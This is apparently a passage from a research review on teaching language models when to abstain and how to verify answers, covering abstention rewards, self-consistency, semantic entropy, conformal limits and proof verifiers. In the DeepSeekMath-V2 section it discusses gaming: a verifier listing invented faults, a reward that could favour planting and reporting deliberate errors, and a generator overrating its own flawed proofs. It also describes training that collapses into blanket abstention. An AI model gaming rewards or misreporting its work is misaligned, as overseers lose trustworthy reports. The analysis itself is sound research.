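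The reward favours the right choice on each problem, but every problem updates the same weights. Suppose the model always solves half the problems and solves the other half 40% of the time, for an average of 70%. At a penalty of 9.38, answering an easy problem earns 1 on average, while answering a hard one earns 0.4 − 0.6 × 9.38, or about −5.2. If training mainly adjusts a general tendency to abstain, the hard problems increase that tendency about five times as strongly as the easy ones reduce it, and the model starts abstaining on both kinds. At a penalty of 2.34, the two effects roughly cancel, which is why the average success rate determines the critical value.

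The collapse is then hard to reverse. Once the model abstains in all eight attempts at an easy problem, every attempt earns 0, so GRPO has no differences in reward to train on. Answering would still earn a higher reward on average, but the model no longer produces answers. In the two runs with the highest penalty, answers disappeared from the training samples between steps 40 and 80.

This explanation is plausible but partly inferred. Bottman and Oblomkov measured how much updating a model on one kind of item shifts its verdict on another, and found that the effect carried over almost fully. They used logic and code tasks, so abstention on arithmetic might work differently.

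The starting success rate alone doesn't determine whether a model learns to decline. At 1.25 times the critical penalty, answering scored better than declining only if accuracy was above 0.75. The model started at 0.70 but still ended up answering 94% of the problems. Training had improved its arithmetic, and its accuracy when answering passed 0.75 within 40 steps. The "race" in the paper's title is between this improvement and the spread of the safe reply. At four times the critical penalty, accuracy when answering reached only 0.77 and 0.80, below the required 0.90.

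The improvement was real, because accuracy also rose from 0.71 to 0.79 in a run that almost never abstained and so couldn't gain by dropping hard problems. A control on the logic task supports the same account. It replaced the checker with random rewards of the same average size, so the model earned nothing extra by improving. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, the model kept giving honest verdicts in five of the runs with a checker, while all nine runs with random rewards collapsed.

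The run at 1.25 times the critical penalty was also somewhat selective. It abstained on 11% of the problems that the model had originally solved in at most five of eight attempts, and on 1% of the rest. The experiment used one small model, one set of problems and six runs, so it can't show where blanket abstention begins in general.

Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a high reward for the risky option and lowering it once the model has improved. For abstention, that would mean raising the penalty for wrong answers during training. On a harder version of the logic task, models trained this way stayed at least 67% honest, while models trained on the final reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15% before partly recovering.

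Reinforced hesitation, which Mohamadi, Wang and Li proposed in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), also trains models by scoring abstention separately. According to Bottman and Oblomkov, one penalty made the model abstain too often for a while, and a harsher one made it abstain on everything permanently. Mohamadi and colleagues interpreted the temporary phase as the model learning when to abstain. Another possible explanation is that the model's answers improved enough to be worth the risk of a penalty before it settled into permanent abstention.

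TruthRL shows that collapse isn't inevitable. Before training, Llama was right on 38% of the questions it answered without retrieval, which would put its critical penalty at about 0.6. TruthRL's penalty is 1, yet the trained model still answered half the questions and was right on 60% of them. Knowing when to abstain may be easier for factual recall than for arithmetic, because a model has often either learned a fact or not, but it can make a mistake at any step of a calculation. TruthRL's models were also several times larger.

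### Does the reward set how often a model abstains?

Even a model that abstains selectively may not respond to the size of the reward. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained TruthRL models with different rewards for abstaining, keeping 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. If an abstention earns a, answering pays better when

p > (1 + a)/2

At a = −1, an abstention is penalized as much as an error, and Qwen2.5-7B answered nearly every question. At a = −0.9, the threshold for answering is still only 5%, but coverage dropped abruptly on all three question sets. Further increases in a, up to 0, changed coverage little and not always in the expected direction.

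In the main experiments, the reward for abstaining, a, was −0.5, 0 or 0.5, which corresponds to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. Coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points across the three rewards in eight of nine combinations of model and question set. This may be partly because few questions have a success rate between 25% and 75%, so that even an ideal model would hardly change its behaviour. But although the trained models had learned something about which questions to decline, they also answered more questions than the reward justified. At a = 0.5, fewer than 75% of the answers were right in six of the nine combinations, so a model that always abstained would have earned a higher reward on those test questions.

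### Leaving the choice to a separate selector

A system can also let the model answer everything and have a separate selector decide which answers to show. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with prompting and reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B. A prompt gave the model a confidence threshold τ. A right answer scored 1 − τ, a wrong one scored −τ and an abstention scored 0, so answering had a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right was above τ.

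The team trained the model three times with each of four versions of reinforcement learning. They also built two selectors. One was a filter that took P(True) from the original model, corrected it using 500 labelled questions, and showed an answer only if the result was above the threshold τ. The other was a trained selector, a copy of the model with a small set of added weights, trained on 8,000 examples to predict whether an answer was right.

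The table gives results for 2,000 questions from TriviaQA, averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. The numbers of right and wrong answers are calculated from the reported coverage and error rates.

| Method | Right answers per 100 questions | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the prompt, no training | 45.3 | 34.1 | −0.141 |
| Reinforcement learning, same penalty at every threshold | 31.9 | 14.4 | −0.027 |
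| Reinforcement learning, penalty follows the threshold | 21.5 | 6.1 | 0.009 |
| Filter using corrected P(True) | 15.6 | 4.6 | 0.024 |
| Trained selector | 26.4 | 4.5 | 0.042 |
| Always abstaining | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The trained selector let through about 11 more correct answers per 100 questions than the filter, with the same number of errors. The gain came from ranking answers better, with an AUROC of 0.852 against 0.779 for P(True). Fitting a correction to the P(True) score with the same 8,000 labels brought no gain.

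Reinforcement learning removed most of the prompted model's errors, but it also removed a third to more than half of its right answers. Changing the details of the reward had less consistent effects. Making the penalty vary with the threshold helped in two of the three repetitions and hurt in the other. In an earlier set of runs, however, a model trained with penalties scored 0.167 higher than one trained with right-or-wrong rewards, so the model did learn something from the penalty itself.

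These runs used only 504 training questions, while the trained selector learned from 2,000. Terven and colleagues don't conclude that reinforcement learning can't teach abstention, but they identify an obstacle that mirrors the collapse to permanent abstention. If all eight sampled responses are answers, a higher penalty τ lowers every reward by the same amount, and GRPO cancels the change when it compares each reward with the group average. The penalty can therefore affect learning only when a group contains both answers and abstentions.

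A model that never tries "I don't know" can't learn that abstaining is rewarded. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026), Jha and colleagues varied both the reward for abstaining and the preceding supervised training. Terven and colleagues report that too little exploration limited learning on open-ended tasks in that study, which is consistent with this explanation.

None of the methods had a positive average score on a second set of questions, NQ-Open. The trained selector came closest, with 5.4 right answers and 4.1 wrong ones per 100 questions, but showing no answers would still have scored higher at these thresholds. The team had fitted the confidence scores on TriviaQA and used them on NQ-Open unchanged. Exact-match grading also made the results look worse by rejecting some valid answers. Correcting the cases that a person reviewed brought the selector's score close to zero.

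### Better abstention or better answers?

To compare methods fairly, Zhang, Wang and colleagues hold coverage equal and separate two reasons why one method might make fewer errors than another. Let c be coverage and r₀ the share of wrong answers before training or selection. The error rate among the answers given is then

r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

G_ans is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of abstentions that were on questions the starting model had got wrong.

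For example, suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it abstains on 40 questions, 32 of which it originally got wrong, so G_dis is 32/40, or 0.8. Training also corrects a net 6 of the 60 answers it still gives, so G_ans is 6/60, or 0.1. That leaves 50 − 32 − 6 = 12 errors among 60 answers, an error rate of 20%. With the same abstentions but no corrections, the error rate would have been 30%.

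The team applied this to TruthRL on three models and three sets of factual questions. On average, 84.3% of its abstentions were on questions the starting model had got wrong. The figure was 59.5% for an external threshold on token probabilities and 84.6% for one on the semantic entropy of sampled answers. TruthRL's remaining advantage was that its answers had improved.

That suggested a simpler recipe, which the team calls TAPS, short for "train for accuracy, then post-hoc select". They trained each model with a right-or-wrong reward, fitted a probe to its activations, and withheld the answers the probe scored lowest. The table compares average error rates among the answers given. Each row uses the coverage of a different method that trains the model to abstain. UCPO is a later reinforcement learning method that adjusts the value of abstaining during training.

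| Method that sets the coverage | Error rate of that method | Probe on the starting model | TAPS with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, with abstention earning 0 | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

When two methods answer the same number of questions, the one with fewer errors gives more right answers. External selection beat R-Tuning and UCPO even without further training of the model. The results against TruthRL were much closer. Across the three rewards for abstaining, TAPS had the lower error rate in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower on average. That advantage came entirely from the reasoning model, Qwen3-8B. On the other two models, TruthRL was ahead by 0.3 points.

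The recipe depends on refitting the selector after training. Accuracy training often weakened the model's own confidence signals, especially in Llama-3.1-8B, where token probabilities, P(True) and semantic entropy all got worse at ranking answers. The probe held up better because the team fitted a new one to each trained model. The tests covered only short factual questions and models of about 8 billion parameters.

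The two approaches also differ in how much a developer can adjust coverage later. With an external selector, changing a single threshold can set coverage anywhere from 0 to 100%. Training a model to abstain sets its coverage, and adding a selector can only lower it, because the selector has no answer to show when the model has written "I don't know".

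## Checking an answer by sampling more answers

Probes and trained selectors need labelled answers to learn from. Self-consistency needs only more samples from the same model.

### Voting over several solutions

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) sampled 40 worked solutions to each problem and kept the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. With Google's PaLM-540B, this vote solved 74.4% of the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K, compared with 56.5% for a single solution written by always choosing the most probable next token.

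In one of the paper's examples, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model has to find the distance between the stops. The single solution subtracted 20 from 60 and gave 40. Two sampled solutions reached the right answer, 25. One subtracted both distances from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and then subtracted 20. Voting helps because different correct methods lead to the same answer, while mistakes often lead to different wrong answers. The right answer can therefore win with 40% of the votes if the other 60% are spread across different wrong answers.

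On GSM8K, accuracy was also higher when more of the samples agreed with the winner, which supports using self-consistency as a measure of confidence.

### Weighting the votes

Wang, Wei and colleagues also weighted each vote by the probability the model assigned to the whole solution, adjusted for length. Accuracy was 74.1%, no better than with equal votes, because the model assigned very similar probabilities to right and wrong solutions.

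Weighting votes by confidence helps only if confidence differs between answers to the same question. Suppose four of ten samples give the right answer with 80% confidence, and six give the same wrong answer with 50% confidence. The weighted vote is 3.2 to 3.0, and the right answer wins. But if the confidence score reflects only how hard the question is, all ten samples get the same weight and the wrong answer wins. AUROC is usually calculated across questions, so a high AUROC doesn't guarantee useful weights.

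This may be why weighting votes by stated confidence helped RLCR in one study and slightly hurt it in another. Li and colleagues kept only the most confident tenth of the solutions, but this saved no computation because they had to generate each solution in full before averaging its confidence.

Another approach collects more information from each sample. Wang, Wang and Huang (2025), in *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models*, had the model list several answers in order of preference and combined the lists with three voting rules. One is instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the least popular first choice and transfers its votes to the next choice on each list. If four of nine samples put A first, three put B first, and two put C first and B second, a plain vote picks A. Instant-runoff voting eliminates C and transfers its two votes to B, which wins five to four.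 Wang and colleagues report that ranked voting beat the baselines on six question sets.

### Stopping early

Generating forty solutions takes about forty times as much compute as generating one. Wang, Wei and colleagues found that accuracy usually levelled off quickly as they added samples, and they recommend starting with five or ten, which give most of the improvement.

A system can also choose the number of samples separately for each question. If it plans to take 40 votes, it can stop once an answer has 21 without changing the result, which saves 19 samples when the first 21 all agree. Stopping after five identical answers saves more but can change the result. If the model gives its most common answer 90% of the time, the first five samples will all give that answer in 59% of cases. If it gives that answer only half the time, this happens in 3% of cases. The rule therefore saves the most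 samples on questions the model answers consistently, including those where it keeps making the same mistake.

### Checking the sentences of a long answer

A biography has no final answer to vote on, so *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) compares each sentence with other versions of the whole text. Known facts should recur across versions, while invented details should vary. GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style passages about people and other subjects, then 20 more versions of each. A language model then judged whether each of the 20 versions supported each sentence in the original passage. A "yes" counted as 0 and a "no" as 1, and these were averaged, so a sentence supported by only five versions would score 0.75.

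Human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The team measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is highest when a method ranks all the false sentences above the true ones. On a scale of 0 to 100, random scores would get 73, the best method based on GPT-3's own token probabilities got 87.5, and the sampling method got 93.4. Some passages were wrong from start to finish, which made the task easier. When the team left those passages out and looked only for seriously wrong sentences, random scores got 29.7, token probabilities 38.9 and the sampling method 53.2.

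Manakul and colleagues also tried four comparisons that need less computation. A small classifier trained to detect contradictions scored 92.5 on the main test, nearly as much as the language model. Counting words alone worked fairly well, scoring 85.6, because a sentence was more likely to be false if it contained a word that seldom appeared in the other versions. *SelfCheck-Eval*, a later detector, pools words with similar meanings before counting them, so that a synonym doesn't make a sentence look unusual.

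The best method checks each sentence against each version, so a passage of about eight sentences with 20 versions needs about 160 judgements, in addition to generating the versions. Fewer versions may be enough, since cutting them from 20 to four lowered the correlation with human ratings of whole passages only from 0.78 to 0.76.

### Counting meanings instead of wordings

Even short answers can be hard to count when a model phrases them freely. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a language model judges. If p is the share of samples in a group, the simplest version of semantic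 entropy is

H = −Σ p ln p

where the sum runs over the groups. A higher value means more disagreement.

One question in the paper asks what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. The right answer is a mutant protein called KRAS G12C, but a model sometimes names a different mutation, G12D. Suppose that six of ten samples say G12C, three say G12D and one names an unrelated protein. The entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

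If all ten samples had the same meaning, the entropy would be 0, and with ten different meanings it would be ln 10, or about 2.30. A method that compared exact wording would also give 2.30 if each sample used a different phrase, even if they all meant the same thing. Entropy also depends on how the minority votes are divided. If the other four samples each named a different target, the most common answer would still have 60% of the vote, but the entropy would rise to about 1.23.

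The main version of the method weights the samples by their probabilities, though simple counting worked about as well. Farquhar and colleagues tested six chat models on five sets of questions, with ten samples per question. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a probe. The probe did even worse when its training questions came from a different set. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no training.

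These results are hard to reconcile with the near-chance AUROC that Huang and colleagues found for semantic entropy in newer chat models. Farquhar and colleagues used models from 2023 and full-sentence answers, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell why their results disagree.

Grouping by meaning also requires judgement about how much detail matters. When some samples gave a launch date as "1998" and others as "1 October 1998", the method put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable.

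Running a program is a more objective test of its meaning. In *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) have a model write several programs and test inputs for a task, then group the programs that give identical outputs. The system declines the task if no group is large enough or the entropy is too high.

The model also writes the test inputs, so they can be misleading. Three correct programs for computing the nth Fibonacci number might give different outputs for a negative n, which the task never defined. The system therefore discards inputs that make many programs crash or give widely varying outputs. Zhou and colleagues report that the share of declined tasks that should have been declined was, on average, 26.5 percentage points higher than with the best existing method.

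### Setting a limit on errors

None of these scores comes with a natural cut-off for abstaining. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, choose one that keeps errors below a stated limit, α. Their score is the number of other samples that match the chosen answer, and the system abstains if the score is too low. They set the cut-off using n questions with known answers. For each possible cut-off, they count the wrong answers the system would still give, w, and take the lowest cut-off that satisfies

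(w + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 questions and a limit of 5%, the system may give at most 49 wrong answers. The extra 1 covers the worst case, in which it also gets the next question wrong, making 50 wrong answers to 1,000 questions. If the next question is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, the expected chance of a wrong answer is at most 5%.

This reasoning requires the known and future questions to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistics. A system calibrated on trivia loses its guarantee when users start asking about medicine. Replacing the model also invalidates the guarantee, because the old and new match counts come from different models.

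Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee limits wrong answers only as a share of all questions, including those on which the system abstains. A system that answers 10% of questions and gets half of those wrong therefore meets a 5% limit. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible sets of calibration questions, so one unlucky set can give a cut-off that is too low. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues offer a stricter version that splits the calibration data into parts, finds a cut-off for each, and uses the highest. With three parts, there is at least a 95% chance that the error rate is no more than about 2.7 times the limit.

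Zhou and colleagues calibrate their cut-offs by a related method, with the same restriction on future tasks, although they report that the rules transferred well between two sets of programming problems. They describe their guarantee as applying to each new task, but the theorem they rely on limits only the average risk over tasks.

In tests with Google's Gemini Pro, conformal abstention kept errors within the limit. It abstained much less than methods based on token probabilities on a dataset with long responses, and did about as well as they did on TriviaQA, which has short answers.

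The limit on errors holds even if agreement is a poor guide to accuracy, but coverage is then lower. Suppose that on 8% of questions, all the samples agree on a wrong answer. These questions have the same match count as those with unanimous right answers, so no cut-off can separate them. To meet a 5% limit, the system would have to abstain on every question.

### Two answers from four leading models

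Kalai and colleagues tested a simple form of resampling on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in February 2026. Each model answered all 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice. The same model then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the system gave the first answer. Otherwise, it replied "I don't know".

The table shows the results when the question didn't mention scoring. The percentage of wrong answers is the accuracy minus the score with a penalty of 1. All percentages are rounded.

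| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check | Share of checked answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% | 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% | 37% |

The check removed more wrong answers than right ones from all four models, but it also lowered their accuracy, so a developer who cares only about accuracy would reject it. Even a modest penalty for errors makes the check worth using. For GPT-5, it removed about 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones per 100 questions, so it raises the score if the penalty for an error is more than about 0.23 points. For Gemini 3 Pro, the break-even penalty is about 0.53 points.

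Kalai and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the scoring stated in each question. When errors carried no penalty, abstaining had no advantage, so each model picked the better of its two answers, which raised accuracy by one or two percentage points in all four models. The next table shows the average scores with a 1-point penalty for each error.

| Model | Scoring unstated, no check | Scoring unstated, with check | Scoring stated, no check | Scoring stated, with check |
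|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Adding just one sentence to the prompt to state the penalty helped Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 about as much as the check did. For the other two models, the check helped more. The gains from the two methods partly overlap. For Grok 4, the check added 0.19 points when the prompt didn't state the scoring but only 0.04 when it did, presumably because the model was already declining many of the questions on which its answers varied.

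With penalties of 3 and 9, the check still improved the scores. Without it, all four models scored below zero even though the question stated the penalty, so they would have done better by never answering.

The check needs a second answer and a judgement for every question, and reasoning models generate a lot of text for each. The whole experiment cost $2,779. Kalai and colleagues chose this check for its simplicity and note that other methods may be more effective or efficient.

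### When the samples share a mistake

Resampling can't expose a misconception that a model repeats every time, so Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only "confabulations". These are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning another sample might well differ.

Taking more samples can make a vote less accurate. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time, one particular wrong answer 45% of the time and various other wrong answers the rest of the time. With one sample, the right answer wins 40% of the time. With 1,000 samples, it wins only about 4% of the time, because the winner is then almost always the answer the model is most likely to give. PaLM-540B's most common answer across 40 samples was wrong on about a quarter of GSM8K problems.

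The two-answer experiment gives a rough measure of how often current models repeat their errors. About a third of the wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 passed the check, compared with about two-thirds of those from Claude Opus 4.5. Claude's higher share may reflect which questions it answered rather than more consistent errors overall. Without the check, it declined about 33% of the questions, while the others declined 7% or less. If it tended to decline questions where its answers would have varied, its remaining errors would be the more stable ones.

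The model would probably not repeat all the errors that passed the check every time. A model that gives a particular wrong answer 60% of the time will give it twice in a row 36% of the time, and ten samples would usually reveal the disagreement. The judge's mistakes could also push the figures either way. But with only two samples, requiring both to agree is already the strictest cut-off. GPT-5 still answered 14% of all questions wrongly under that rule, so conformal abstention with this check could meet a 10% limit only by declining every question.

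The benefit of making the samples more varied depends on where the variety comes from. Wang, Wei and colleagues compared two sources using LaMDA-137B, another Google model. Voting over 40 orderings of the worked examples in the prompt raised GSM8K accuracy from 17.1% to 19.2%, while voting over 40 sampled solutions raised it to 27.7%. Combining answers from several models did much worse than sampling from one. A weaker model adds mistakes of its own, even though different models may share fewer mistakes.

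Outside information can expose errors that the samples share. Manakul and colleagues repeated their test with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article in place of GPT-3's 20 versions. On the easier task, the score hardly changed, from 93.4 to 93.6. On the harder one, in which the passages were only partly wrong, it rose from 53.2 to 65.3. The sampling method would have marked true details as doubtful if GPT-3's other versions left them out, so part of that gain may come from avoiding those mistakes.

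## Verifiers trained apart from the generator or together with it

Comparing a model's samples can't reveal a mistake they all share. A verifier trained on labelled answers sometimes can, because the labels contain information that the samples don't.

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues trained a second model to score complete solutions in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They sampled many solutions to each problem and kept the one with the highest score. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues found that verifiers trained on labels for each step worked better than those trained on labels for the outcome alone. Huang, Chen and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) that models seldom fixed their own reasoning errors without outside feedback.

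Developers have since trained models to correct themselves, first with examples and then with reinforcement learning over several attempts, as Wu and Raghunathan (2026) describe in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*. Reasoning models also check their work without prompting, but *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses in which most of these checks had little effect on the final answer.

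A developer can use a verifier to reward the generator (the model that writes the answers) during training, to choose among finished answers, or to prompt a revision. If the verifier only supplies rewards, nothing explicitly checks new answers after training unless the generator has learned to check itself. If the verifier prompts a revision, its criticism of one answer becomes part of the input for the next, so the criticism can change what the generator writes without changing the generator's weights.

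### Accepting bad steps and rejecting good ones

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes soundness errors, where the verifier accepts a wrong step, from completeness errors, where it rejects a right one. In the system the paper studies, a generator proposes one step at a time and the verifier either accepts it or asks for another. If the verifier rejects too many proposals in a row, the system replies "I don't know".

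Suppose a solution has ten steps and the generator gets each one right half the time. The table compares two verifiers that are equally accurate on an even mix of right and wrong steps, assuming that their errors are independent and that the system can try as often as it needs.

| Verifier | Wrong steps accepted | Right steps rejected | Finished solutions with no wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0.1% |
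| Lenient | 20% | 5% | 15% |
| Strict | 5% | 20% | 55% |

The strict verifier does much better because rejecting a right step only costs another attempt, while accepting a wrong one spoils the whole solution.

Balcan and colleagues prove a general version. Let γ be the share of problems on which the generator always has at least some fixed chance of proposing a right next step. With probability at least 1 − δ, training yields a system for which

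- the chance of a wrong solution is at most ε_s
- the chance of "I don't know" is at most (1 − γ) + ε_c + ε_s + δ

where ε_s and ε_c depend on how many soundness and completeness errors the verifier can make while learning. Wrong answers therefore depend only on soundness errors, and completeness errors lead to abstention.

Avoiding every soundness error can greatly increase the total number of mistakes a learner makes. Suppose the right verifier is one of 1,024 candidates. If both kinds of error are allowed, the learner can follow the majority of the remaining candidates. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of them, so it makes at most 10. A learner that must never accept a wrong step has to reject whenever any remaining candidate would. In the worst case, each candidate rejects a different solution, so each mistake eliminates only one candidate and the learner makes 1,023. If it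 were allowed one soundness error, it would make only one mistake in that same case, because it could accept everything until that error revealed which solution is bad.

The proof also identifies a risk in training a verifier apart from the generator, which may behave differently after a rejection. In one constructed example, wrongly rejecting a correct step makes the generator likely to propose a particular wrong step that it otherwise almost never produces. A verifier trained on recordings of a perfect verifier would never encounter this sequence, because a perfect verifier never rejects a correct step. To keep soundness errors low, the verifier has to learn from the situations that its own decisions create. These results are theoretical and assume that one of the candidates is perfect.

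### A proof writer that grades itself

A checker that compares final answers can't assess most proofs, and where there is an answer, it can't tell whether the model reached it by bad reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a language model to verify proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked experts to grade a sample. The experts gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one.

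The verifier lists a proof's faults and then gives a grade. Its first reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its grade and the experts' grade. Because this reward ignored the list of faults, the verifier could get the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right grade and listing invented faults.

To prevent this, experts also graded the verifier's critiques, and the team trained a meta-verifier to judge whether the listed faults were real and justified the grade. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score raised the average quality of the verifier's critiques from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of grading accuracy. But the quality scores came from the meta-verifier, so part of the gain may reflect its biases.

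The generator had a similar problem. When the team asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the external verifier easily found faults. It could repair a proof when given outside criticism, but it did not judge its own work as strictly. The team therefore rewarded both the proof and the self-assessment:

reward = 0.76 × proof grade + 0.24 × (1 − |self-grade − proof grade|) × critique score

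The verifier assigns the proof grade, and the meta-verification check assigns the critique score, which measures how well the self-assessment is justified. A response in the wrong format receives no reward. The table shows the reward when the critique score is 1, its maximum.

| Verifier's grade | Generator's self-grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
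| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The generator always gets a higher reward for admitting a fault than for hiding it, and a much higher reward for a correct proof than for an honest account of a bad one. But the self-grade isn't a calibrated probability, because if the verifier will give either 1 or 0, the generator maximizes its expected reward by claiming a 1 whenever it has a better than even chance of getting one.

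The formula may also reward deliberate errors on hard problems. Suppose a generator has a 10% chance of producing a correct proof and can't find the faults in its own proofs. Always claiming that the proof is correct scores 0.10 on average, while planting an obvious fault and reporting it scores 0.24. This problem resembles the flaw in the confidence rewards that Tan and colleagues tested, although Shao and colleagues don't report that their model learned to plant faults.

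In each round, the team trained the verifier first and then started the generator from the verifier's weights. From the second round, the verifier started from a model that had learned both to generate and to verify proofs. As the proofs improved, their faults became harder to find, so the team sampled many critiques of each proof and used repeated meta-verification to decide which faults were real. A proof received the lowest grade that enough confirmed critiques supported, or 1 if no critique found a genuine fault. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human grading entirely.

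The final model searched for proofs by writing, verifying and revising them. For each problem, it began with 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each, or 4,096 in all. In each round, it paired each of the 64 best proofs with eight critiques and wrote a revision for every pair. The search stopped after 16 rounds or when a proof passed all 64 checks.

Experts graded the best proofs. The model solved five of six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. At the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it solved four of six and earned partial credit on another. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. The proofs of all the fully solved problems passed every check, and on the others the model usually identified the real faults.

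Other results are weaker evidence because the team's own verifier did the grading. On 91 problems with one attempt per proof, DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only DeepSeekMath-V2 had been rewarded in training for satisfying that verifier. On problems shortlisted for the 2024 Olympiad, the proofs with the highest self-grades also scored well above average. This shows that the self-grades agree with the verifier, which is what training rewarded, but it isn't independent evidence that the proofs are correct.

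The self-assessment comes after the answer and so can't change it, as with the confidence that an RLCR model states. But the system uses the self-assessment to request revisions until the model gives itself full marks or runs out of attempts. The reward also encourages the model to find and fix faults while it is still reasoning. It is unclear how much this contributed, because the paper doesn't compare the model with one trained without the self-assessment term.

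### Does learning to judge teach a model to solve?

Chen and colleagues tested a more extreme option by rewarding a model only for judging solutions. They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on mathematics problems. At each step, the model wrote solutions, a checker labelled them by comparing their answers with the reference answers, and the model earned a reward for correctly judging whether a solution was right. They balanced right and wrong solutions so that the model couldn't do well by always giving the same verdict. A second set of models earned rewards only for solving the problems, and a third alternated between the two tasks.

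The solving columns show average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. The judging columns show accuracy at judging solutions written by another model, a 7B version of Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

| Model size | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to judge | Solving, alternating | Judging, untrained | Judging, trained to solve | Judging, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
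| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 22.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 29.4% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 40.3% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Models trained only as judges solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them. They also used fewer tokens, about a quarter as many in the case of the 7B judge.

The judges still learned mathematics with an answer key, because the labels that rewarded them came from the reference answers. A judge can assess a proposed answer by solving the problem and comparing the results, so training to judge may include a good deal of practice at solving.

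Training to solve may also have been a weak baseline. In a separate test of the 1.5B model, majority voting over 32 solutions answered 52.2% of MATH500 problems correctly before training, 54.2% after training to solve and 55.2% after training to judge.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the reverse doesn't hold, and that learning to solve problems doesn't teach a model to judge solutions. Their results support this for the two smaller models, since training to solve left the 1.5B model's judgement almost unchanged and made the 3B model's worse. But it improved the 7B model's judgement by 4.4 points, nearly as much as the 5.0 points from training to judge. The asymmetry may therefore be a weakness of small models, though with only three sizes from one family, the trend could be due to chance. Wu and Raghunathan also found that training Qwen3-8B to solve problems made it slightly better at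 checking its own work.

Another experiment tested whether training as a judge helps a model while it is still solving a problem. The team took partial solutions to 1,545 problems, had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes, and asked each model to continue. The model trained as a judge recovered much more often than the others, while training to solve problems helped only a little. This suggests that the judge had learned to notice and correct errors as it wrote, not just comment on them afterwards.

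At every model size, alternating between the two tasks gave higher average accuracy than training only to solve. It also did better than mixing both tasks within each training step. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes a related method in a much larger model, with 560 billion parameters. Meituan is a Chinese technology company whose researchers also worked on the smaller experiments. Whenever the generator stopped improving, they started a verification phase in which the model judged its own recent attempts, with an emphasis on hard cases.

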